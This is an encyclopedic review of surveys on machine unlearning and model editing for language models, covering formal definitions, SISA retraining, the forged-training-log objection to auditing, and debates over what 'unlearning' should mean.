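# Surveys of machine unlearning and model editing for language model safety

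## What unlearning, editing and their surveys are

Machine unlearning means making a trained machine learning model forget something, such as a person's data, a copyrighted book or instructions for a weapon. Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a particular fact in a trained model while leaving the rest alone. Both try to avoid building a new model. Researchers first worked on unlearning in fairly simple statistical models and later turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since 2022 they have also written many reviews of unlearning and editing, and plenty of readers know the two fields mainly through those reviews. It is still unsettled whether a model that no longer shows a piece of knowledge has lost it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information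 that resists recovery.

### How a language model holds what it learned

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word a little more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. The developer then releases the parameters without the training text, and the model needs no copy of that text to answer questions.

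Training a model on a conversation that includes somebody's birthday links the person to the date in the model's parameters. Deleting the stored conversation does not change those parameters, so the model may still give the date in a new conversation. Shi Zenglin, a computer scientist at Hefei University of Technology, gives this example in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a newspaper article on whether deleting chat records makes a model forget.

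Researchers partly know where such links are stored. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformer, the design that most language models share, as a stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers pass information between the words of the text, and feed-forward layers add information from their own parameters. Several studies found that the feed-forward layers work rather like a lookup memory, in which particular patterns in the input retrieve particular content.

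A model is only loosely like a database. A database record has an address, so an administrator can delete it and check that the neighbouring records are intact. In a model, a fact can be spread over many parameters, each of which can also serve many other facts. Shi's team ran into this problem when they applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles images as well as text. The resulting model disclosed nothing private, but it was useless. When asked which city a certain person lived in, it repeated a single word over and over, and it produced the same word when asked about the hair colour of a person in a photograph.

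Finding the source material is also hard, whereas in a database a search would find it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot know which documents, quotations and near-copies support that behaviour in a corpus of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

### One request to forget, one request to correct

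*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) outlines how researchers expect unlearning to be used. A developer releases a model, and people who suspect that it was trained on their data can ask the developer to remove what it learned about them. The developer then runs an unlearning method and releases an updated version.

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer must remove, in this case the pages in the training data that concern the woman. The retain set is the remaining data, or a sample of it, on which the model should perform as before. Many methods adjust the parameters so that the model does worse on the forget set, and use the retain set to limit the damage elsewhere. The retrained reference is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set.

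That last model may never exist, but it is the reference for what forgetting should look like. It would not have learned the woman's birthday from the deleted pages. It would still write fluent English and know about her home town, and it might make a fair guess at her nationality from her surname. An unlearned model that gives no answer whenever her name comes up reveals nothing about her, but it behaves differently from the reference. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, a March 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, notes that full retraining is too expensive for modern language models, which is why most recent work uses methods that aim to approximate the reference.

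A request to correct a fact, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to identify a document. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model names Trump as president of the USA and the developer wants it to name Biden. Editing researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit replaces the object. The edit works if the model gives the new name, including when someone asks about the "head of government". It must also leave the model's answer about the British prime minister unchanged, which the field calls locality. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so a model edited this way in 2023 would now need the edit reversed.

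Wang and colleagues treat unlearning and editing as separate tasks because, they argue, unlearning targets particular training data, while editing targets knowledge more generally. In practice the two overlap, because a developer can overwrite a fact and describe the result as forgetting. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association.

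### Where the two fields came from

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave unlearning its name. Cao and Yang, then at Columbia University, observed that a service copies data, computes statistics from it and trains models on it. They called this trail the data's lineage. One member of their laboratory had lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The owner later deleted the search record, but its influence remained, and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone.

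Cao and Yang also had the law in mind. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under that ruling. Privacy was only one of their reasons. An attacker who slips false examples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the operator then needs the detector to forget those examples. Entries that are wrong by accident can also make a recommendation engine's suggestions worse.

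They treated retraining without the unwanted data as the obvious solution but objected that it was slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed more than a day to retrain. They instead rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depends on a small number of sums over the training data. For example, a simple spam filter that works from counts of how often each word appears in spam can forget a message by subtracting that message's words from the counts and recomputing. With this approach, Zozzle forgot a sample in less than a second.

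A large language model has no such short list of totals. Each training step starts from the parameters that all the earlier steps produced, so a document's contribution gets mixed into every later step. Demand for deletion still grew. Ren and colleagues cite Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, and the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Safety researchers later wanted to remove hazardous knowledge too, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

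Model editing was developed to keep models up to date as the world changes after training. Wang and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that could not describe the footballer Lionel Messi's latest achievements. A developer can fine-tune such a model, training it a little further on new text, but this takes considerable computing power and can damage knowledge unrelated to the update. Wang and colleagues trace precise editing to computer vision, where Bau and colleagues changed what an image generator produced by treating one of its inner layers as a memory that they could rewrite. Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to facts in language models in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), using fine-tuning under a constraint that protected other knowledge.

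### Surveys, systematizations and position papers

A survey gathers the papers on a topic and sorts them, usually by technique. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sort editing methods by how the new fact gets into the model. The strength of surveys is their coverage, but the people who write them seldom rerun the methods, so a claim about what a method achieves often comes from its inventors. Zhang and colleagues are one exception, since they ran experiments with well-known editing methods for their 2024 review.

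Computer security has a more demanding form of survey, the "systematization of knowledge" paper, marked by the prefix "SoK" in its title. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has included such papers since 2010, according to the website *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*. In its 2027 call, the symposium asks for an important new viewpoint on an established area, compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a convincing new taxonomy. It warns that it may reject surveys without such insights before full review. USENIX Security, another large conference, also expects these papers to analyse existing approaches and identify their gaps as well as summarise them. Ren and colleagues' paper fits this description because it reorganises the unlearning literature by whether a method is meant to remove knowledge from the model or only to stop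 the model from showing it.

A position paper argues for a view. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a track for such papers with its *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023). Its 2026 rules require a title that states the position and an "Alternative Views" section that answers credible opponents. Reviewers judge whether the argument deserves attention, even if they disagree with it. For example, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that the term should be reserved for methods that aim to match the retrained reference. They observe that a request to "forget Stephen King" could mean the author's biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions, so the words alone don't determine a forget set. They also sort the literature into five groups by purpose, so a paper written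 mainly to persuade may still contain a useful classification.

### The main reviews, 2022 to 2026

Reviews sometimes give different years for the same work because publication can come well after the first public draft. The dates here for the six general surveys of language model unlearning from 2025 come from the comparison in Xu and colleagues' March 2026 survey.

- 2022: Nguyen and colleagues, *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*. Unlearning across machine learning in general; formally published in 2025.
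- October 2023: Wang and colleagues, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. A broad survey of editing methods.
- December 2023: Yao and colleagues, *Editing Large Language Models*. A shorter overview of the problems and methods of editing.
- January 2024: Zhang and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. A review of editing with experiments.
- January 2025: Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. Unlearning methods by how far and how deeply they change the model.
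- January 2025: Barez and colleagues, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The limits of unlearning as a safety measure.
- February 2025: Liu and colleagues. Unlearning from the definition of the task through to its applications.
- February 2025: Geng and colleagues. Methods, evaluation and benchmarks, meaning standard tests.
- 2025: Thaker and colleagues. A position paper that calls unlearning benchmarks weak measures of progress.
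- 2025: Youssef and colleagues. A position paper on the safety risks of editing.
- June 2025: Ren and colleagues. The systematization paper on removal and suppression.
- October 2025: Le-Khac and Truong. Methods and benchmarks, with attention to threat models, which specify what an attacker can do.
- October 2025: Qiu and colleagues. Methods by the stage at which they act: in training, after it, or when the model answers.
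- January 2026: *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). Methods, evaluation and open challenges.
- March 2026: Xu and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*. Forgetting for safety, and forgetting as a way to study or improve a model.
- June 2026: Yoon and colleagues. The position paper on the word "unlearning".
- September 2026: Xu and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Research up to 25 August 2026, including AI agents with memory and tools.

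### Who relies on them

Several of these reviews are explicitly intended for practical use. Wang and colleagues offer their analysis to practitioners choosing an editing method, and *Unlearning in LLMs* ends by describing itself as a roadmap for researchers and practitioners. Ren and colleagues hope to guide policy decisions on data removal and privacy. A developer handling a deletion request, or a regulator judging whether the developer's response is adequate, will probably rely on a summary table's account of each method rather than read the scores of technical papers behind it.

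Small choices of wording therefore matter. Ren and colleagues label one large group of methods "removal-intended", which describes an aim, but a hurried reader could take it for a result and tell a customer that the data has gone. Shi makes a related point about tests, which is that a model that answers "I don't know" may simply have learned to decline. New researchers also tend to adopt a field's benchmarks along with its definitions. In their March survey, Xu and colleagues repeat a warning from Thaker and colleagues that benchmarks can overstate or understate how well a method works. A survey that compares methods by their benchmark scores will reproduce any such errors.

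The quality of computer science reviews has also become a problem. arXiv, the server where most AI researchers first post their papers, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept reviews and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and 404 Media quoted its complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv attributed much of this volume to language models. Antoniak (2026) tested that explanation with two detection methods in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* and found that machine-written text was more common in reviews than in other papers, although the other papers were far more numerous and included almost six times as many machine-written ones. A computer science review posted to arXiv after October 2025 should at least have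 passed peer review somewhere, but readers need to check whether an older one did.

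## Forgetting as equivalence to retraining: the privacy surveys

The surveys of 2022 to 2024 grew out of privacy research, and most of the models they cover are classifiers, which sort images or records into categories. They judge forgetting by comparing the model after unlearning with one retrained without the deleted data. They disagree about which methods match the retrained model and whether anyone could verify the match.

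### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, from the random starting parameters to the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. For this reason Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, define success through probabilities. Call the retrained reference R and the unlearned model U, and let T be any set of possible models, for example all those that give a certain date when someone asks for a certain woman's birthday. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset, forget set and T,

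Pr(U ∈ T) = Pr(R ∈ T)

Here Pr(U ∈ T) is the probability that the unlearning procedure produces a model in the set T. Retraining from scratch meets the condition automatically.

A "model" in this definition can mean its parameters or only its outputs, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some researchers call the output version weak unlearning. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines exact removal in terms of outputs. If only outputs count, a developer could in principle meet the definition by hiding the data instead of removing it, using a filter on the answers of a model whose parameters still hold the data. Nguyen and colleagues include output filters among approximate methods.

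Approximate unlearning relaxes the equation into two inequalities:

Pr(U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ T) + δ

Pr(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ T) + δ

The number e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities can be from 1, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare outcomes that would exceed that limit. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Suppose 1% of retrained models happen to give the woman's correct birthday. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearning procedure must produce such a model between about 0.8% and 1.2% of the time.

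The lower limit rules out excessive forgetting. If 60% of retrained models would guess her nationality from her surname and the unlearned model always refuses, the procedure fails unless δ is at least 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues also restate the rule for ε alone, but they use the logarithm of the difference between the probabilities when they should use the logarithm of the ratio. Perfect unlearning would fail their version, because the difference would be zero and zero has no logarithm.

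Guo and colleagues showed in 2020 how to meet such a guarantee for linear models. Their method estimates how far the best parameters would move if the forget set disappeared, and makes that move in one step:

w_new = w + B⁻¹Δ

Here w is the current parameters, Δ is the gradient of the model's error on the forget set (the direction in which that error grows fastest), and B describes how the error on the retain set curves around w. The estimate is slightly off, so Guo and colleagues add random noise to the original training objective to hide what remains. Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn*, point out that the method needs a convex error function, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites several attempts from 2025 to extend certificates to neural networks.

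Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the result, would satisfy the inequalities for a single deletion without any unlearning. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, most models trained this way lose a good deal of accuracy.

None of these definitions requires the model to get a forgotten example wrong. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. A model retrained without one clear picture of a 7 will almost certainly still recognise it, because it has seen thousands of similar ones. Mercuri and colleagues therefore take the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted data as the baseline, and driving the unlearned model's accuracy down to zero usually moves it away from that baseline. Because a retrained model can still get deleted examples right, accuracy on them is a weak test of unlearning. If the original,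 retrained and unlearned models all score 95% on the deleted data, we cannot tell from the scores whether the unlearning did anything.

### Cheaper retraining with SISA

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. With a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, for instance, the developer could divide the data at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model on each, so that every example affects only one model. The developer also divides each shard into slices and trains its model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a copy of the model after every stage. All 20 models answer each query, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.

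To delete an example, the developer takes the copy of its shard's model saved just before the slice containing the example, and retrains from there without it. The other 19 models were not trained on the example, so they don't change. The result has the same distribution as a SISA system retrained from scratch, but not the same distribution as a single model trained on all the data.

One deletion affects one shard, or 5% of the data, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 19/20 for one random deletion and (19/20)^20, or about 36%, for 20. Twenty deletions in one batch therefore affect about 12.8 shards on average, or 64% of the data, even though they remove only 0.002% of the examples. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, slicing saves only about a third of the shard's retraining on average for a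 single random deletion, because the later stages take the most computation and are the most likely to need repeating.

Mercuri and colleagues report that SISA, using 20 shards of 50 slices each, was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a shopping dataset, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. More shards would make deletion faster, but each model would learn from less data. On the two easier datasets, accuracy dropped more noticeably beyond 20 shards.

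The standard analysis also implicitly assumes that deletion requests are independent of the model, but people may well ask for deletion because of the model's predictions about them. Gupta and colleagues modified SISA in 2021 to handle such requests.

### Where the surveys draw the line

All these surveys distinguish exact from approximate unlearning, but by different criteria. Nguyen and colleagues go by whether the two distributions are equal. Mercuri and colleagues also require an unlearning algorithm to come with a certificate, a set of claims that outsiders can recompute, and they hold that experiments alone are not enough where privacy is at stake. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, go by whether the method retrains on the remaining data. Qu and colleagues describe exact methods more loosely, as those that aim to eliminate the data's influence completely, generally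 with some retraining.

DeltaGrad, a method from 2020, saves information during training and later uses it to quickly estimate the model that retraining would have produced. Mercuri et al. and Li et al. classify it as approximate, but Qu et al. classify it as exact. By the definition above it is approximate, because its estimate need not have the same distribution as the retrained model. Someone who reads only Qu et al.'s table could wrongly conclude that DeltaGrad guarantees complete erasure.

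Qu and colleagues also ran DeltaGrad themselves, which few surveys do. They trained a small network on MNIST and deleted between 0.1% and 30% of the examples. When they chose the deletions evenly, accuracy fell only from about 87.35% to 87.25%. When 30% of the deleted images were 4s, accuracy fell to 79.21% at the largest deletion, while accuracy on 9s rose from 82.9% to 88.3%, presumably because the model now mistook fewer 9s for 4s. DeltaGrad took 12.5 seconds for the smallest deletion, against 42.2 for retraining, and 21.2 against 29.2 for the largest. These results are useful for judging running time and fairness, but Qu and colleagues did not test whether the deleted images had stopped influencing the model.

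The surveys rely heavily on the right to be forgotten, sometimes carelessly. The abstract of Nguyen and colleagues' survey says regulations already require removal from trained models, but its introduction says that deleting the database records satisfies them. Mercuri and colleagues consider the legal position unclear and suggest that this is partly why there is no standard guarantee. Qu and colleagues doubt that approximate methods fit the right at all, because most of them start from the model rather than the data. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) goes furthest, calling unlearning "neither necessary nor sufficient" to guarantee the right. Plain retraining could be used instead, and a person would still need things that no unlearning algorithm provides, such as proof of owning the data and an audit for leaks.

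Their confidence about verification varies just as much. Nguyen and colleagues include it in their workflow. The developer audits the unlearned model and, if it fails, retrains from scratch, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. Qu and colleagues, who covered work from 2015 to 2022, found only one paper on verification, and they thought it nearly impossible to tell from outputs alone whether approximate unlearning had taken place. In that paper, Sommer and colleagues had users plant a backdoor in their own data, a hidden pattern with a deliberately false label. If the model still gives the false label for inputs containing the pattern after the supposed deletion, the data probably still influences the model.

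Li and colleagues distinguish evaluation, in which a developer measures its own method, from verification, in which a user checks a developer who may be lying to save money or keep valuable data. Users can verify unlearning with planted patterns, but only if they plant them before handing over the data, and the developer may detect them. By 2024, there was enough work on verification for *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* to make it one of its four main categories.

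### Leaks caused by unlearning

Exact unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a company deletes Alice's data and releases the retrained model. An attacker with access to both versions can compare them and attribute any difference to Alice. Chen and colleagues built such an attack, which uses both models' outputs to infer whether a record was in the original training data. The attack was less successful against SISA and when deletions exceeded 0.2% of the data. Salem and colleagues reconstructed deleted samples from changes in the outputs of image classifiers.

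Attackers can also misuse deletion requests. Marchant and colleagues designed training examples that take a lot of computation to remove, which an attacker can contribute and then ask to have deleted. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues, collects research on both problems and treats the unlearning system itself as a source of leaks. Meeting the definitions of unlearning does not protect against Alice's attacker, because they compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference and not with the model that the public saw before.

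### The objection from forged training records

Thudi, Jia and colleagues raised a more basic objection before most of these surveys appeared. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that a developer can reach the same parameters with or without a given example, so the parameters cannot show whether the developer used it. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone. A builder who paints well can do the same with bricks that were not identical, by painting the unused brick to look like hers.

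A developer can forge a training log because of how neural networks learn. Each training step averages the corrections computed from a small batch of examples, and many different batches give nearly the same average. Suppose a regulator asks for a log of the saved parameters at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. The regulator reruns each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded parameters, since different hardware never reproduces a computation perfectly. A dishonest developer can start from the true log and, for every step that used the forbidden example, replace the batch with one that lacks the example but gives almost the same update. The model is unchanged, but the log now describes a training run that never used the example.

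Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier trained on MNIST. They drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around one millionth, and it stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They also proved that such forgeries exist for the standard training algorithm at any error tolerance above zero, provided the developer can keep collecting data and choose the batch size. The experiment was small, and they acknowledged that a stricter check might catch this forgery.

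This defeats any attempt to prove deletion by showing that the parameters are close to retrained ones. Li and colleagues, citing Tarun and colleagues, report that closeness isn't necessary for forgetting either, since many different sets of parameters could count as having forgotten. The two inequalities are less affected because they describe a procedure over all its possible runs. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but a guarantee about a procedure doesn't help a user if the developer never ran it. They conclude that an auditor must examine the procedure, and they suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer proves cryptographically that it carried out a particular calculation.

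The surveys cover this argument unevenly. Li and colleagues give it a section and note that none of the ten earlier surveys they compared had covered the debate. Mercuri and colleagues want auditors to have enough information, such as source code, to repeat past deletions. They credit Thudi and colleagues with a "Proof of Unlearning", although Thudi and colleagues proposed that proof only to show that it could be forged. Nguyen and colleagues describe a cryptographic protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues that comes closer to an answer. The developer commits to a fingerprint of the training data at each update and proves that the model was trained on data without the deleted items, and that none of them were added back later. Eisenhofer and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on SISA. It can establish that a particular record is gone, but it would presumably not detect a near-copy under another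 name.

### What breaks for language models

In 2024 the general surveys began to include language models, usually as one application among several. *A Comprehensive Survey*, for example, covered them alongside graphs and image generators. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) observed that researchers and companies still had not agreed on the field's scope or techniques. The retraining standard fit language models poorly in at least three ways.

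Mercuri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training a modern model could take weeks and millions of dollars, and SISA doesn't solve this problem. With 20 shards, a developer would have to train 20 language models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them for every question. With 50 slices per shard, the developer would also have to store 1,000 model copies. The ImageNet result suggests that the benefit could be small on a difficult task.

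SISA also depends on an index of where every example is. Nobody has such an index for a fact like a birthday, and a company that adapts someone else's released model may have no access to the training text. Nguyen and colleagues discuss unlearning without the original training data, but the methods they describe are for classifiers that must forget a whole category, such as one person's face, rather than a single fact like a birthday.

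Repetition is the hardest problem because it affects the definition of forgetting as well as the method. If 100 pages scattered at random through the corpus mention the woman's birthday, removing them all would touch 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, so SISA would save almost no retraining. If she finds only one of the pages and asks for its deletion, the developer can unlearn it exactly, with a valid proof, and the model will probably still give her birthday, because it could learn the date from the other 99.

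## What is to be forgotten: data, facts, concepts or capabilities

The woman with the 100 pages wants a date forgotten, but the definitions in the privacy surveys apply to pages. Surveys of language model unlearning use the same word for both, and for several other targets as well. The amount of training text that a developer would have to leave out varies enormously between them:

| Kind of target | Example | Training text that would have to go |
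|---|---|---|
| Training example | One page that gives the woman's birthday | That page |
| Fact | Her birthday | Every page that states or implies the date |
| Entity | The woman herself | Every page about her, including pages that don't name her |
| Work | A Harry Potter novel | The book, and perhaps quotations, summaries and reviews |
| Concept | Spiderman | Comics, film reviews, fan fiction, toy catalogues and so on |
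| Behaviour | Insulting users | Insulting text of every kind, some of which also helps a model recognise insults |
| Capability | Solving mathematical problems | Unclear, since many kinds of text may contribute |

The first row is the forget set as the privacy surveys use the term. Further down the table, it gets harder to say which texts belong in the set, and for a broad capability there may be no sensible answer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. Retraining can exclude particular pictures, but it can't target a pattern the model learned from many different sources, so a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

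### How the surveys define the target

One of the earliest reviews, *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), mixes two targets. Its stated goal is for a model to forget "knowledge associated with certain concepts in the training data", but its formula is defined on a set of training samples. The formula also rewards outputs on those samples that differ as much as possible from the original model's. Retraining without those samples would often produce no such difference. If one of them says that water boils at 100 degrees, a retrained model will still agree with the original, and that agreement counts as a failure under the formula.

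In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) define unlearning as eliminating the influence of "unlearning targets" and removing the associated capabilities. A target can be particular data or a broader concept. In their view, removing the influence of data is often crucial for protecting intellectual property, while removing capabilities is more practical for safety. Their table of earlier studies lists private information alongside toxic language, gender bias and hallucination. They acknowledge that earlier work often draws no clear boundary between what a model should forget and what it should remember.

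*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the target of unlearning as "specific knowledge or behaviors" and uses a collection of texts as examples of it. The updated model should neither show nor retain anything that the examples demonstrate. In the privacy surveys, by contrast, the texts themselves are the target. Barez and colleagues think unlearning suits privacy requests best, because those involve identifiable pieces of data, and that its limits are more severe when it is used to control capabilities.

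Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget an entity, a term they use very broadly to cover people, books, biases and capabilities. They report that researchers usually turn an entity request into a text request by collecting or generating samples about the entity. The survey's stated goal is then only that the model should no longer memorise those samples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, outside artificial tests, nobody has settled which samples to include. They cite attempts to decide this by legal analysis or by mapping the relationships between pieces of data, but these depend on manual work in each domain.

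Other surveys never settle on a target. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) refers to "undesirable data" in one place and "specific information or behaviors" in another. It does separate two experimental set-ups. In one, researchers fine-tune a model on new material and then make it forget part of that material, so they know the exact forget set. In the other, they try to remove knowledge the model gained in its original training, probably from many sources, and use a sample of text to represent that knowledge. The same formula covers both set-ups, although only the first has a complete forget set. Lizzo and Heck's *Unlearning in LLMs* moves between "knowledge or data", "information or behaviors" and unwanted internal representations in its introduction and taxonomy, without formally defining any of them. *Machine Unlearning*, the comprehensive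 general survey from 2024, gives the target as "concepts and behaviours", but uses copyrighted text as an example, although text is neither a concept nor a behaviour.

Xu and colleagues are the most explicit in their September 2026 survey. They point out that a request need not identify any training data. It may be unclear which records the model learned a fact from, and a chatbot's stored memories of a user may never have been part of its training. They classify targets as content or capability, and by size, from a single instance through an entity or concept to a whole domain. One of their examples is ToolDelete, which removes a model's learned ability to use a particular software tool while preserving its ability to use other tools. They warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can miss records that contributed to the target.

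Papers that propose new methods still conflate forgetting data with forgetting knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) uses "forgetting knowledge" and "forgetting set" as two names for one subset of the training data. The two are different if, for example, the knowledge is a person's birthday and the subset contains only one of the 100 pages that state it.

### Untraining and unlearning

Two position papers from 2026 try to correct the terminology. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) start from the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, while learning improves its performance on the whole range of cases the examples came from, including new ones. They propose a parallel distinction between untraining, which reverses training, and unlearning, which reverses learning.

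Let D be the training data and S the forget set. Let S_full be every example in D that shows the behaviour or concept that S represents. The two goals are then:

Untraining: the updated model should match one trained on D without S.

Unlearning: the updated model should match one trained on D without S_full.

"Match" means that the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, for instance as measured by the inequalities with ε and δ. The privacy surveys therefore define untraining. Unlearning has to generalise, because the developer supplies only some examples of the behaviour and the method must remove all of it. If S contains every example, the two goals coincide.

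Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. The original model classifies them all correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the many others in the data. It gets the star wrong, because the data contain few other stars. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies all the other shapes correctly.

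The circles and the star differ in how far the model depended on having seen them. Researchers measure this with a memorisation score:

memorisation = Pr(correct, trained with the example) − Pr(correct, trained without it)

Suppose models that saw a particular circle in training classify it correctly 99% of the time, and models that did not see it manage 98%. The circle's score is the difference, 0.01, so untraining it should change almost nothing. If the figures for a star are 99% and 20%, its score is 0.79, and untraining it should make the model much worse at recognising it. If every example in a forget set has a very low score and little effect on other predictions, the model should be left unchanged when untraining them, but unlearning what they represent could still require a drastic change.

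There is some evidence that methods for one goal fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data. Methods designed for when the developer has found all the corrupted examples failed badly when only some had been found. Li, Wang and colleagues found that some common methods stopped a model from producing the sentence it was supposed to forget, but not from producing paraphrases of it. Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal. A model retrained without that sentence might well produce the paraphrases if other pages contained the same information, but a model that has unlearned the information should not.

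Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unlearning is only a sketch. In practice, a developer may be unable to list S_full, and a partial sample may fit more than one behaviour. They also exclude general capabilities such as edge detection (finding outlines in an image), because so many different examples contribute to them that there is no natural subset to leave out. The definition therefore works for some behaviours but not for those in the bottom row of the table.

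### A narrower meaning for "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues take the opposite course and reserve "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other names to most of what language model papers now call unlearning:

- Suppression lowers the probability of particular outputs.
- Obfuscation disturbs the model's internal activity so that it gives confused or uninformative answers.
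- Editing replaces an association with a different one.
- Refusal trains the model to decline, for example by answering "I don't know".
- Inference-time intervention leaves the parameters alone and controls the running system with filters, special prompts or changes to word probabilities.

The paper aims to sort by purpose, but it defines several of its five groups by technique and acknowledges that the groups overlap. For example, a developer could use any of the five to stop a chatbot from discussing a certain person.

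The two papers use "unlearning" for different things. Yoon and colleagues use it for deleting one user's emails from a model's training, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Triantafillou and colleagues use it for removing what a model knows about biological weapons with the help of sample documents, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppressing a capability. They disagree less about substance, since both judge success against a retrained model. If a developer could list all of S_full, removing its influence would meet both definitions of unlearning.

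The new terms don't yet produce consistent labels either. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as stopping the model from producing Harry Potter content, whether it learned that content from the novels, blog posts or news articles. That would be unlearning as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, but they list the study under untraining, as an attempt to remove specified copyrighted text. Yoon and colleagues classify it as editing because the method trained the model on replacement answers.

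### Three hard cases

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the model keeps that fact and also knows that the tower is in Paris, it can infer that Paris is the capital. It would therefore have to forget one of those two facts as well, and the request doesn't specify which. Untraining a single sentence about the capital would change almost nothing, because thousands of other pages repeat the fact. Unlearning it in the broader sense requires a list of every text that conveys it, which might include an ordinary news report about the president's return to the capital. Leaving out all of those texts would remove much of what the model knows about France.

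Current methods have trouble with chains of dependent facts. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues in which unlearning one intermediate fact often failed to remove the whole sequence that depended on it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that where to draw the boundary is a policy decision. That seems right, and neither vocabulary makes the decision easier, because someone still has to specify which inferences the model should no longer make.

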